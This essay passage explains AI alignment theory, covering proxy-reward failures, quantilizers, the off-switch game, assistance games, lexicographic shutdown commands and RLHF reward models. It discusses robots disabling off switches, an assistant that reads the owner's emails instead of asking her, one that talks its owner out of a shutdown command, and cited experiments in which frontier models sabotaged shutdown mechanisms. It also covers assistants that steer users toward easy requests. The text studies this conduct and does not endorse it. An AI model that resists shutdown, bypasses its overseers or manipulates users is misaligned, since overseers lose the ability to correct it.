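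Suppose the objective mentions only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below 0. The site starts with high diversity and well-being, and the agent gradually sacrifices both equally.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

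At first everyone gains, because revenue and quality were scarce. Later the site gives up more than it gets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, pursuing any objective that leaves out an attribute will eventually push the true value below any level we name. Every large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

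This model doesn't need independent rewards, but it assumes that the objective ignores some attributes completely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report an objection by Neth, who suggests that an objective could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

Cross and colleagues show that such an objective can also fail. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The owner wants a balance, but if the agent weighs the two differently than the owner does, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

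They also consider a stronger guarantee, that training makes the agent's values match human values to within a small margin in all but a small fraction of situations. However small the margin and the fraction, some objective meets this guarantee and still leads to the worst possible outcome, because it follows human values almost everywhere but rates the worst state highest.

For example, two trains approach a junction with four possible settings, and they crash if both turn. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the crash. If an objective matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1, an agent that maximises it will make the trains crash.

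Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They call the objective with the spike unnatural and cite evidence that learned functions tend to be simple. Marklund and colleagues claim more broadly that every proxy with too little information fails on average if the agent optimises it fully. That claim relies on the independence assumption.

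### Optimising less

In all these models, the harm comes from optimising a faulty objective too strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimisation can beat doing nothing, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best without any information. It then shifts probability towards policies with high proxy scores, but pays a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This multiplies each policy's starting probability by

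e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of optimisation. At 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policy with the highest score.

According to the theorem, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy carries no more than that amount and lets the agent do better on average than V₀ at some positive λ. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

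The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. When λ is small, the average gain is about λ times that multiple times the variance of the starting policies' true values. If two policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, so a multiple of 0.1 gives a gain of about 0.001λ. The noise does little harm at first, because it favours the worse policy as often as the better one.

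The grid company's score is a different kind of proxy, because its error is systematic. If loosening a threshold is the easiest way to reduce outages, even mild optimisation may lead the agent to do it. The theorem also doesn't tell a designer which λ to use. In practice, developers keep a model close to an earlier version or stop training early, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which gives up some of the possible benefit.

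Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose engineers would consider 1,000 changes to the grid software, and the one disastrous change among them scores highest on the proxy. A maximiser would always choose that change, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would choose it one time in a hundred, which may still be too often for a power grid.

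Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the agent leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but the website in the example above already uses all the available attention, so the true value stays at 16. The result is better if people can change the objective as the agent works. The agent first trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, with the other attributes fixed, and then does the same with well-being and quality. This raises the true value to 20, the highest possible, but people must know what matters most at each stage, and the agent must let them change its objective.

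Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the system is in use, since their theorems concern an objective that the designer fixes in advance. They leave open what the theorems imply for most current systems. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen, and such a model may not be maximising any objective when people use it.

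## A robot with an off switch, and agents that are uncertain of their objective

Marklund and colleagues' theorems concern an objective that a designer fixes before the machine starts work. Russell wants designers to stop fixing objectives in advance. He thinks AI researchers were wrong to apply the textbook's account of human rational choice to machines, because people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines should pursue ours.

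In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives three principles for such a machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

### A payoff that only one player knows

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others turned these principles into mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on something that only the person knows, written θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it by watching the person. The two of them try to maximise

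E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here *s* is the state of the world at step *t*, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, R is the shared reward, and γ is a discount factor.

Older methods for inferring an objective from behaviour treat the person as an expert acting alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is watching and can act to teach it. A cook might put the salt on the table with an exaggerated gesture, which would be wasted effort if the machine were not learning from it.

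### The papers on the desk

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of papers. If they are rubbish, which has probability 0.8, throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner. If she needs them, it is worth −20. She knows which is true, and the robot doesn't. It can throw them out at once without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The three choices are worth:

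Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switch itself off: 0

Wait for her decision: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Although nobody has given the robot a rule about switches, it leaves the switch alone because she will press it only when that makes her better off.

This holds for any belief the robot might have about the action's value U. An owner who decides correctly turns U into max(U, 0), because she allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so

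E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The difference between them is

Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

The first term is the expected gain from good actions that she allows, here 8, and the second is the expected loss from bad actions that she stops, here 4. So Δ is 4, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is sure which it is, one of the terms is zero and waiting has no advantage.

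This argument depends on the owner's knowledge. If lightning pressed the switch half the time, regardless of the papers, waiting would be worth 2. The robot would then have a reason to protect itself from lightning, but still no reason to stop the owner from pressing the switch.

### An owner who makes mistakes

Suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind of papers they are. Waiting is then worth

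0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is less than one third. If the owner is less reliable than that, the robot serves her preferences better by acting without asking.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the probability *q* that she needs the papers is at most one third, the robot should ask only if *e* is below 2*q*/(1 + *q*).

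| Chance that she needs the papers | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its objective will wait only for a person who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

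They also considered a person whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant things. She allows an action of value U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger β means more erratic choices. If β is 10, the owner lets the robot throw out rubbish 73% of the time and papers she needs 12% of the time, so asking her is worth about 5.4. If β is 20, asking is worth about 3.9, and the robot acts at once.

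Keeping a robot deferential by making it permanently unsure can make it less useful. Suppose the papers matter only 1% of the time and the owner errs 5% of the time. Asking is then worth about 9.4 and acting 9.7, so a robot made to ask anyway loses about 0.3 each time, even without counting the demand on her attention. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

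Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on only five statistics. But the irrational person in their model picks the worse option on purpose, which doesn't describe a tired owner well. Real people often make mistakes because they don't know what the robot knows.

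### When each side knows something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a perfectly rational person has an assistant that should sometimes bypass her. She wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

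| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking therefore has an average payoff of 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

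An assistant that could tell her the type of code would do better still. She would run it only when it suited her computer, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always leave the decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer in this way if it can communicate everything it has observed. If it can communicate only part, being able to say a little more may lead it to defer less.

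Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the owner sees only the first digit of the version number, the best result by her own preferences is 1, which she gets when the assistant always asks. If she sees the full number, the best result rises to 4/3, but she has less control because the assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

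This may be acceptable for deleting files. But people want an off switch largely in case the machine has misunderstood what they want, and these examples assume that it shares their payoffs exactly. The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original result needs this assumption.

### A robot that thinks it has learned enough

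As the robot learns about its owner, it has less reason to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has a source of information other than its owner, it may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. If it could find out for certain whether she needs the papers by reading her emails, doing so would be worth 8, compared with 6.8 for asking an owner who errs one time in ten.

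A supporter of the scheme can reply that nothing has gone wrong, since the robot keeps the papers she needs and throws out the rest. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and others in which a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can serve her better than one that follows her orders literally. Even a robot that knows her preferences perfectly has a reason to listen, since she may also know something about the world that it doesn't.

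The reply assumes that the robot has learned correctly. Suppose its designer made it overconfident, and it puts the chance that she needs the papers at one in a thousand when the real figure is one in five. It then expects to gain only 0.02 by asking. If the time she would spend answering is worth 0.1, the robot acts at once. At the real probability, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 7.9. Evidence may eventually correct the estimate, but if the robot started with a probability of zero for her true preferences, Bayes's rule can never raise it. AIXI had the same problem with bad priors.

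A broader prior would help, although the robot would ask more questions and take longer to become useful. It would not help with a possibility that nobody thought to include, so some of the difficulty of writing a correct objective remains. A prior is still an improvement on a fixed objective, because evidence usually moves a wrong probability towards the truth but does not change a wrong number in a fixed objective.

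### What a choice reveals

That evidence consists of human behaviour, and different preferences can produce the same behaviour. The formula for the erratic owner depends only on the ratio U/β. If she allows a certain kind of action 73% of the time, its value U could be 10 with a β of 10, or 1 with a β of 1. Both could also be −10, which would mean that she dislikes the action and tends to choose what she dislikes. The robot cannot distinguish these cases by collecting more observations of the same kind.

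We normally rule out the last case by assuming that people choose what they like more often than not. That is reasonable when someone is choosing lunch, but doubtful when someone is addicted to gambling. The difference between the first two cases matters when the robot makes trade-offs. An owner may choose as consistently about her food as about her papers, even though she cares far more about the food, because she chooses it less carefully. A robot that assumed the same β for both would get the trade-off between them wrong.

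The robot therefore needs a theory of how people make mistakes, and it cannot get one from behaviour alone. Researchers can test such a theory where they already know what people are trying to do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) model how a person acts when building a given house in Minecraft, and their assistant uses this model to infer the intended house from a player's actions. Such a theory is much harder to test on decisions about a career or a marriage, where we have no independent record of the person's goal.

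### Several owners, and owners who change

If a robot has two owners, somebody has to decide how much each one's preferences count, as with the two owners of the trading program. The owners may also have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose it cooks whichever dish has the higher total value for two flatmates. Pasta is worth 5 to Ann and 3 to Bo, and curry is worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Bo, so the robot should cook curry, which has a total of 9 against 8 for pasta. If Ann convinces it that curry is worth only 2 to her, the total for curry falls to 7, so the robot cooks pasta and Ann gains 1.

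Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games. They also suggest a partial remedy: have people reveal their preferences through choices that affect them. If Ann has to demonstrate her tastes in her own meals, then to lie about them she must sometimes choose toast, which is worth 3 to her, over curry, and lose 1 each time. This discourages lying about a single dinner, but lying may still be worthwhile for her if the robot will cook for years.

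Preferences also change over time, and a machine can change them. A robot could raise its score by getting Ann used to toast, which is easy to make. Russell thinks social media systems that maximise clicks do something similar by learning to make their users more predictable. The basic assistance game draws θ once, at the start, and keeps it fixed, so it cannot represent such changes. A designer who lets θ vary must decide whether the robot should serve the preferences Ann has now, those she will have later, or those she would have had if the robot had left her alone. Russell lists this as an open problem.

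### Preferences with gaps, and a command that always comes first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a safe assistant needs the three things in their title. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values outweigh any amount of certain lesser ones.

To argue for uncertainty, they extend the off-switch game to a robot that learns a person's utility function from examples of her choices. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring to her is never its best option. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did.

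Developers who ask someone which of two answers is better usually make her pick one, even if her preferences are incomplete and she cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she has two utility functions and weighs them slightly differently each time. The trader with no preference between Lisbon and her parents might then choose Lisbon on Monday and her parents on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error, and will bypass her if it is confident in its own estimate. If she can answer "I can't compare them", the robot can learn both utility functions and no longer has this reason to bypass her.

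Their third requirement concerns shutdown commands. Suppose a designer gives the robot a bonus of 100 for obeying a command to shut down, and each task it finishes is worth 30. It will obey if resisting would let it finish three more tasks, worth 90, but not if it could finish four, worth 120. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks that would make it resist. An infinite bonus makes every outcome that includes it equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer good work to bad among those outcomes.

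Benavoli and colleagues instead give each outcome a pair of numbers, the first for obeying the command and the second for the tasks. The robot compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. It therefore prefers obeying and finishing no tasks, (1, 0), to disobeying and finishing a thousand, (0, 30,000). If the command is to stay on, the robot gets a 1 for staying on, so it has no reason to shut itself down either. This is a lexicographic goal, like putting safety above any amount of cleanliness, so no single utility function represents it.

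Strict ranking causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If the robot ranks gambles by the average of their first numbers, it will give up any amount of useful work for a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of obeying. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem in a rule such as "do not kill", which would forbid driving to fetch coffee if read literally. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most of this problem.

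Their solution also doesn't account for the robot's influence over whether its owner gives the command. A robot that talks its owner out of giving it still scores 1 for obedience, and it can finish more tasks. They acknowledge leaving out time, and they cite Thornley's observation that an agent may accept a loss now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later.

"Requires" is also too strong as a general claim, because the argument assumes a robot that chooses by expected utility. A simple reflex robot with the rule "stop when someone presses the switch" can be safe to switch off without any uncertainty about preferences. It may be hard to train a capable system to follow such a rule reliably. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. These experiments show that the models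 did not reliably comply, but not that they were maximising a utility function.

### From Minecraft to household requests

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player knows what house she wants, and an assistant tries to help her without knowing. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

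A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' program, AssistanceZero, does better by separating prediction from action, with a network that predicts the rewards and the player's next moves and a search procedure that uses those predictions to plan. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, they completed about 80%, and the player needed only 158 actions. In a study with real players, people also took fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

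*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to ambiguous requests. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and weight each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after getting an answer, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking.

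If the penalty for asking the owner about her papers is 1, asking is worth 7 and acting is worth 4, so such an assistant asks. If she could easily take the papers back out of the bin, the penalty for a mistake might be only 2. Acting would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and the assistant would act without asking. REVOIR likewise asks less when users can easily correct it afterwards.

On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It beat an assistant that always asked by about six percentage points. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. However, the users were language models, and REVOIR relies on a language model's estimate of how well each action would satisfy each possible user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues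 have it pick the best of several candidate actions by that estimate, so it may favour actions that the model overrates, as the editor's marker did with drafts.

Most realistic problems still can't be solved exactly. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over everything the person might want remains too slow while a robot is working. Its proposed method is exact only when one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

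So the idea works in a rich game with real players and in conversations with simulated users. Laidlaw and colleagues hope assistance games will replace the usual way of training chat models on human ratings, but they have not tested this.

### Has the objective gone, or only moved?

The robot with the papers followed the textbook's rule of maximising expected utility when it chose to wait, since waiting was worth 8 and its other options 4 and 0. Once we fix a model of how the person behaves, an assistance game becomes an ordinary decision problem for a single agent, with the person's preferences as a hidden fact about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their approach as a generalisation of the classical rational agent, which seems accurate. If the robot can learn nothing more about what the owner wants, it can average over the possibilities and throw out the papers for an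 expected 4, as a robot with a fixed objective would.

Russell's reform therefore keeps the maximising but moves the objective from the machine's program into the person. The machine can then keep learning about the objective while it works, and has a reason to do so. But designers still have to choose the prior, the theory of human error and the rule for combining several people's preferences, and a mistake in any of these can make the machine confidently do the wrong thing.

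Benavoli and colleagues go further than Russell. A robot that allows for gaps in a person's preferences, or puts one command above everything else, no longer maximises the expected value of a single number. It can still compare its options and reject any that are worse by every standard it has. But when its standards conflict and none takes priority, it must leave the choice to someone else.

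## A chat assistant trained on pairwise comparisons, and whether preferences can stand for values

In an assistance game, a machine learns from its owner while it works. Developers of chat assistants usually collect judgements from many people beforehand, combine them into one score, and train the assistant to score well.

Suppose a patient asks an assistant what her blood test result means. Hardly anyone could write down a formula for a good answer, but most people who read two answers can say which they think is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such judgements into an objective:

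1. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to score answers, so that the ones raters tend to pick score higher.
3. They adjust the assistant until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found that optimising the score too far makes the answers worse. But the score can lose part of what the raters meant even before anyone optimises it.

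### From a choice to a score

To fit scores to choices, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 0.75. The reward model's loss on that comparison is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, if she picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

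As with utilities, only differences between scores matter. The size of a difference measures how reliably raters agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Suppose 90% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The formula gives a difference in score of ln 9, or about 2.2. If only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, because the rest don't realize the warning matters, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Correct spelling therefore adds about five times as much to the score as the warning does.

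### Three raters and a circle

Suppose the assistant has written three answers about the blood test. Answer A is kind and short, B is detailed and short, and C is kind and detailed but long. Three raters have different priorities.

| Rater | Cares most about | Then about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | brevity | kindness | A, B, C |
| Emil | detail | brevity | B, C, A |
| Farah | kindness | detail | C, A, B |

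Each rater's preferences are consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses one with the same two-thirds majorities as an example of preferences that a reward model cannot fit.

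For the formula to give a probability of two thirds, the preferred answer must score ln 2, or 0.69, more than the other. So we need

r(A) − r(B) = 0.69, r(B) − r(C) = 0.69, r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The left-hand sides add up to zero whatever the scores are, because each score is added once and subtracted once, but the right-hand sides add up to 2.08.

If we satisfy the first two equations, C scores 1.39 less than A, and the formula gives C a 20% chance of beating A instead of 67%. The average loss over the three pairs is then 0.81. Giving all three answers the same score lowers it to 0.69, the lowest any scores can achieve. A model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.64.

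The reward model therefore rates the three answers as equally good, just as it would if the raters had no opinion and tossed coins. In the first case the assistant should probably ask the patient what sort of answer she wants, while in the second it hardly matters which one she gets.

The pooled score can give a surprising result even without a cycle. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model gives B the highest score, because B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, while A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Without C, A would have scored highest. Researchers have shown that the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up such wins.

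This result is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice. But developers then have to defend the Borda count as a voting rule, which is a different task from finding out what people prefer.

### What a finer representation exposes

A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list alone. Two answers with the same representation therefore get the same score.

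If the representation records only whether an answer is kind, the model has to give A and C the same score, although two thirds of raters prefer C. If the representation also records detail, the model can tell all three answers apart, but its scores still can't match the whole cycle of preferences. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into these two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit.

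In the blood test example, the avoidable loss is 0.057 for each pair of different answers, whether the representation includes kindness alone or both features. Adding the second feature only changes the type of loss, from entirely embedding loss to entirely agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total:

avoidable loss ≥ 2*e* + ½ℓ²P

Here *e* is the average squared error that the representation introduces into the pairwise probabilities. P is the weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin, and ℓ is the score difference that this margin implies. For two-thirds majorities, ℓ is 0.69. Making the representation finer cannot increase *e* or reduce a lower bound on P.

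They tested this on artificial data with several types of rater, and on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions to the representation, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

If a finer representation keeps everything in a coarser one, a reward model can give the new features no weight and score every answer as before, so its best achievable loss cannot get worse. Where the total rose in the last result, the cause was presumably how the scores were fitted. The finding that a finer representation cannot remove a cycle in the raters' preferences still seems secure. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same limitation, because the trained assistant's probabilities imply a score for each answer.

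### Four assumptions about preferences

Collecting more judgements or using a better voting rule would help with some of this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem starts earlier, with the decision to represent people's values by their preferences. They call this approach "preferentist" and identify four theses in it, of which most methods assume at least two.

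One thesis is that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's errors are often systematic, as when rewording the options changes their choice. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such errors as random noise. They also argue that preferences come from reasons. A rater who picks A over C may want fewer words or fewer medical figures. The comparison does not show which, so we can't tell what she would think of a long answer without figures.

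They propose modelling a decision in stages. A person first judges the options by separate values, such as kindness and honesty. She then weighs those values against each other as far as she is willing to, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses. A utility function records the outcome of the weighing, but not the judgements that went into it.

The next thesis is that maximising expected utility is the standard of rationality for both people and machines. Thornley and Shah raised some of the objections to this when discussing the trader, namely that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences and that any behaviour maximises something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many utility functions are too hard for any practical computation to maximise consistently, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

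They also see a danger in applying the standard to a general assistant. Suppose the assistant earns 0.9 for an easy request and 0.5 for a hard one, and maximises the sum over all its conversations. It then gains 0.4 whenever it talks a user into replacing the hard request with the easy one. Rewarding each task by its own standard does not remove this incentive, because the assistant still adds up the rewards. They suggest giving it preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of requests, so it has no preference about which requests it receives. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

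According to the third thesis, an assistant is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences. But preferences change, which is also a problem for assistance games, and they adapt to circumstances. Someone who has given up hope of a better job may no longer prefer one, and an assistant that followed her current preferences would leave her in the job she has. An assistant could instead try to satisfy the preferences she would have if she were better informed, but that doesn't help when she changes what she cares about without learning anything new.

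The fourth thesis extends this to many people, and the machine should add up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave a strong argument for it in 1955. If everyone's preferences and the machine's satisfy the trader's axioms, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that everyone has a utility function. They also point out that utility theory cannot supply the weights, as the two owners of the trading program found.

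They also ask which preferences we should add up. Most users might enjoy an assistant that writes out copyrighted stories, but a majority of readers is a poor judge of what readers owe authors. If most raters don't notice that a joke demeans a minority, averaging their ratings trains the assistant to tell jokes like it.

### Rational fools and hard choices

Philosophers and economists made similar objections long before chat assistants existed. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists used a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what serves her interests and what she thinks ought to happen. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a torture victim because the thought of torture distresses her is acting from sympathy, and helping makes her feel better. If she isn't distressed but helps because she thinks torture is wrong, she is acting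 from commitment, and may make herself worse off.

A choice made from commitment is therefore poor evidence of the chooser's welfare. A rater may laugh at an answer that insults a colleague and still pick the polite one, because she thinks an assistant shouldn't write insults. The comparison records only her choice. Sen suggested using more rankings rather than abandoning them, including rankings of rankings, which can describe someone who prefers meat but wishes she didn't.

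The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can be compared even when the values at stake share no common scale. Mozart, for example, is clearly a greater artist than a very bad sculptor, so the two can be compared. If the sculptor improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single small improvement seems able to make the pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared as well. Yet neither is greater, and they are not exactly equal, since a slightly better Mozart would not clearly be greater than Michelangelo. Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

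Arguments from small steps are risky, because one could argue in the same way that a single grain of sand is a heap. Some philosophers say instead that it is vague which artist is greater. But if Chang is right, no single score can represent the comparison, because two numbers are always either equal or one is larger.

Chang also thinks that a person whose reasons don't settle a choice can commit to one option and so give herself a reason for it. The trader might make herself someone who stays near her parents. An assistant that assigned Lisbon 0.61 and staying 0.58, and steered her toward Lisbon, would be making the commitment for her.

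### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep the raters but use their choices to learn about standards rather than preferences. Developers rarely ask raters what they would like for themselves, but instead ask which answer follows the instructions better, or which is more truthful or less harmful. A rater who picks the more truthful answer is applying a standard, and her choice is evidence of what that standard requires. On this view, human feedback already aligns assistants with norms for their role, and researchers are wrong to say that it aligns them with human preferences.

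The right target for a general assistant would then be the idea of a good assistant. It would not assume it knows what the user wants. It would help the trader understand both options without presenting either as better. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and would refuse to help her harm other people. A self-driving car or a content filter would have different norms, suited to its job.

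Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by a system should agree on its norms. For instance, authors might be able to veto the copying of their work, even if readers would greatly enjoy the copies. Where actual agreement is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome.

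That seems right for a rule against helping with violence. It is less obvious for the blood test. Kindness, detail and brevity are all norms of good assistance, and Dina, Emil and Farah could endorse all three and still disagree about the answers. Somebody also has to predict what people would agree to, and a developer who does this has a lot of freedom. The proposal works better for limiting what an assistant may do than for choosing between acceptable answers.

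### Thicker accounts of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to replace the preference ordering with what they call thick models of value. The two papers share some authors, so their criticisms are not independent. A preference ordering can record that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or because of pressure from her family. A thick model would record what she cares about and how her values support each other, for example that she values honesty because it makes trust possible.

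Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model of value to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. Such a model would distinguish a value from a craving or a passing fashion, while leaving people free to hold different values. When a user asks for help with her health, for instance, an assistant might find out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

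Their best argument is that learning a person's values from her preferences relies on a theory of value, even if an unstated one. There are infinitely many pairs of options, so one has to select a few to ask about. To find out whether she values integrity, one might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind. But to know that this question is revealing, one must already have some idea of what integrity is.

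Their proposal is much less developed than their criticism. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The proposal would also give considerable power to whoever decides what counts as a real value. If a model classified a woman's religious observance as social pressure, that classification would be contested, and she might reasonably prefer a system that only recorded what she chose.

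*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers mean by values. It reports that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a substitute, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% specify whose values they refer to.

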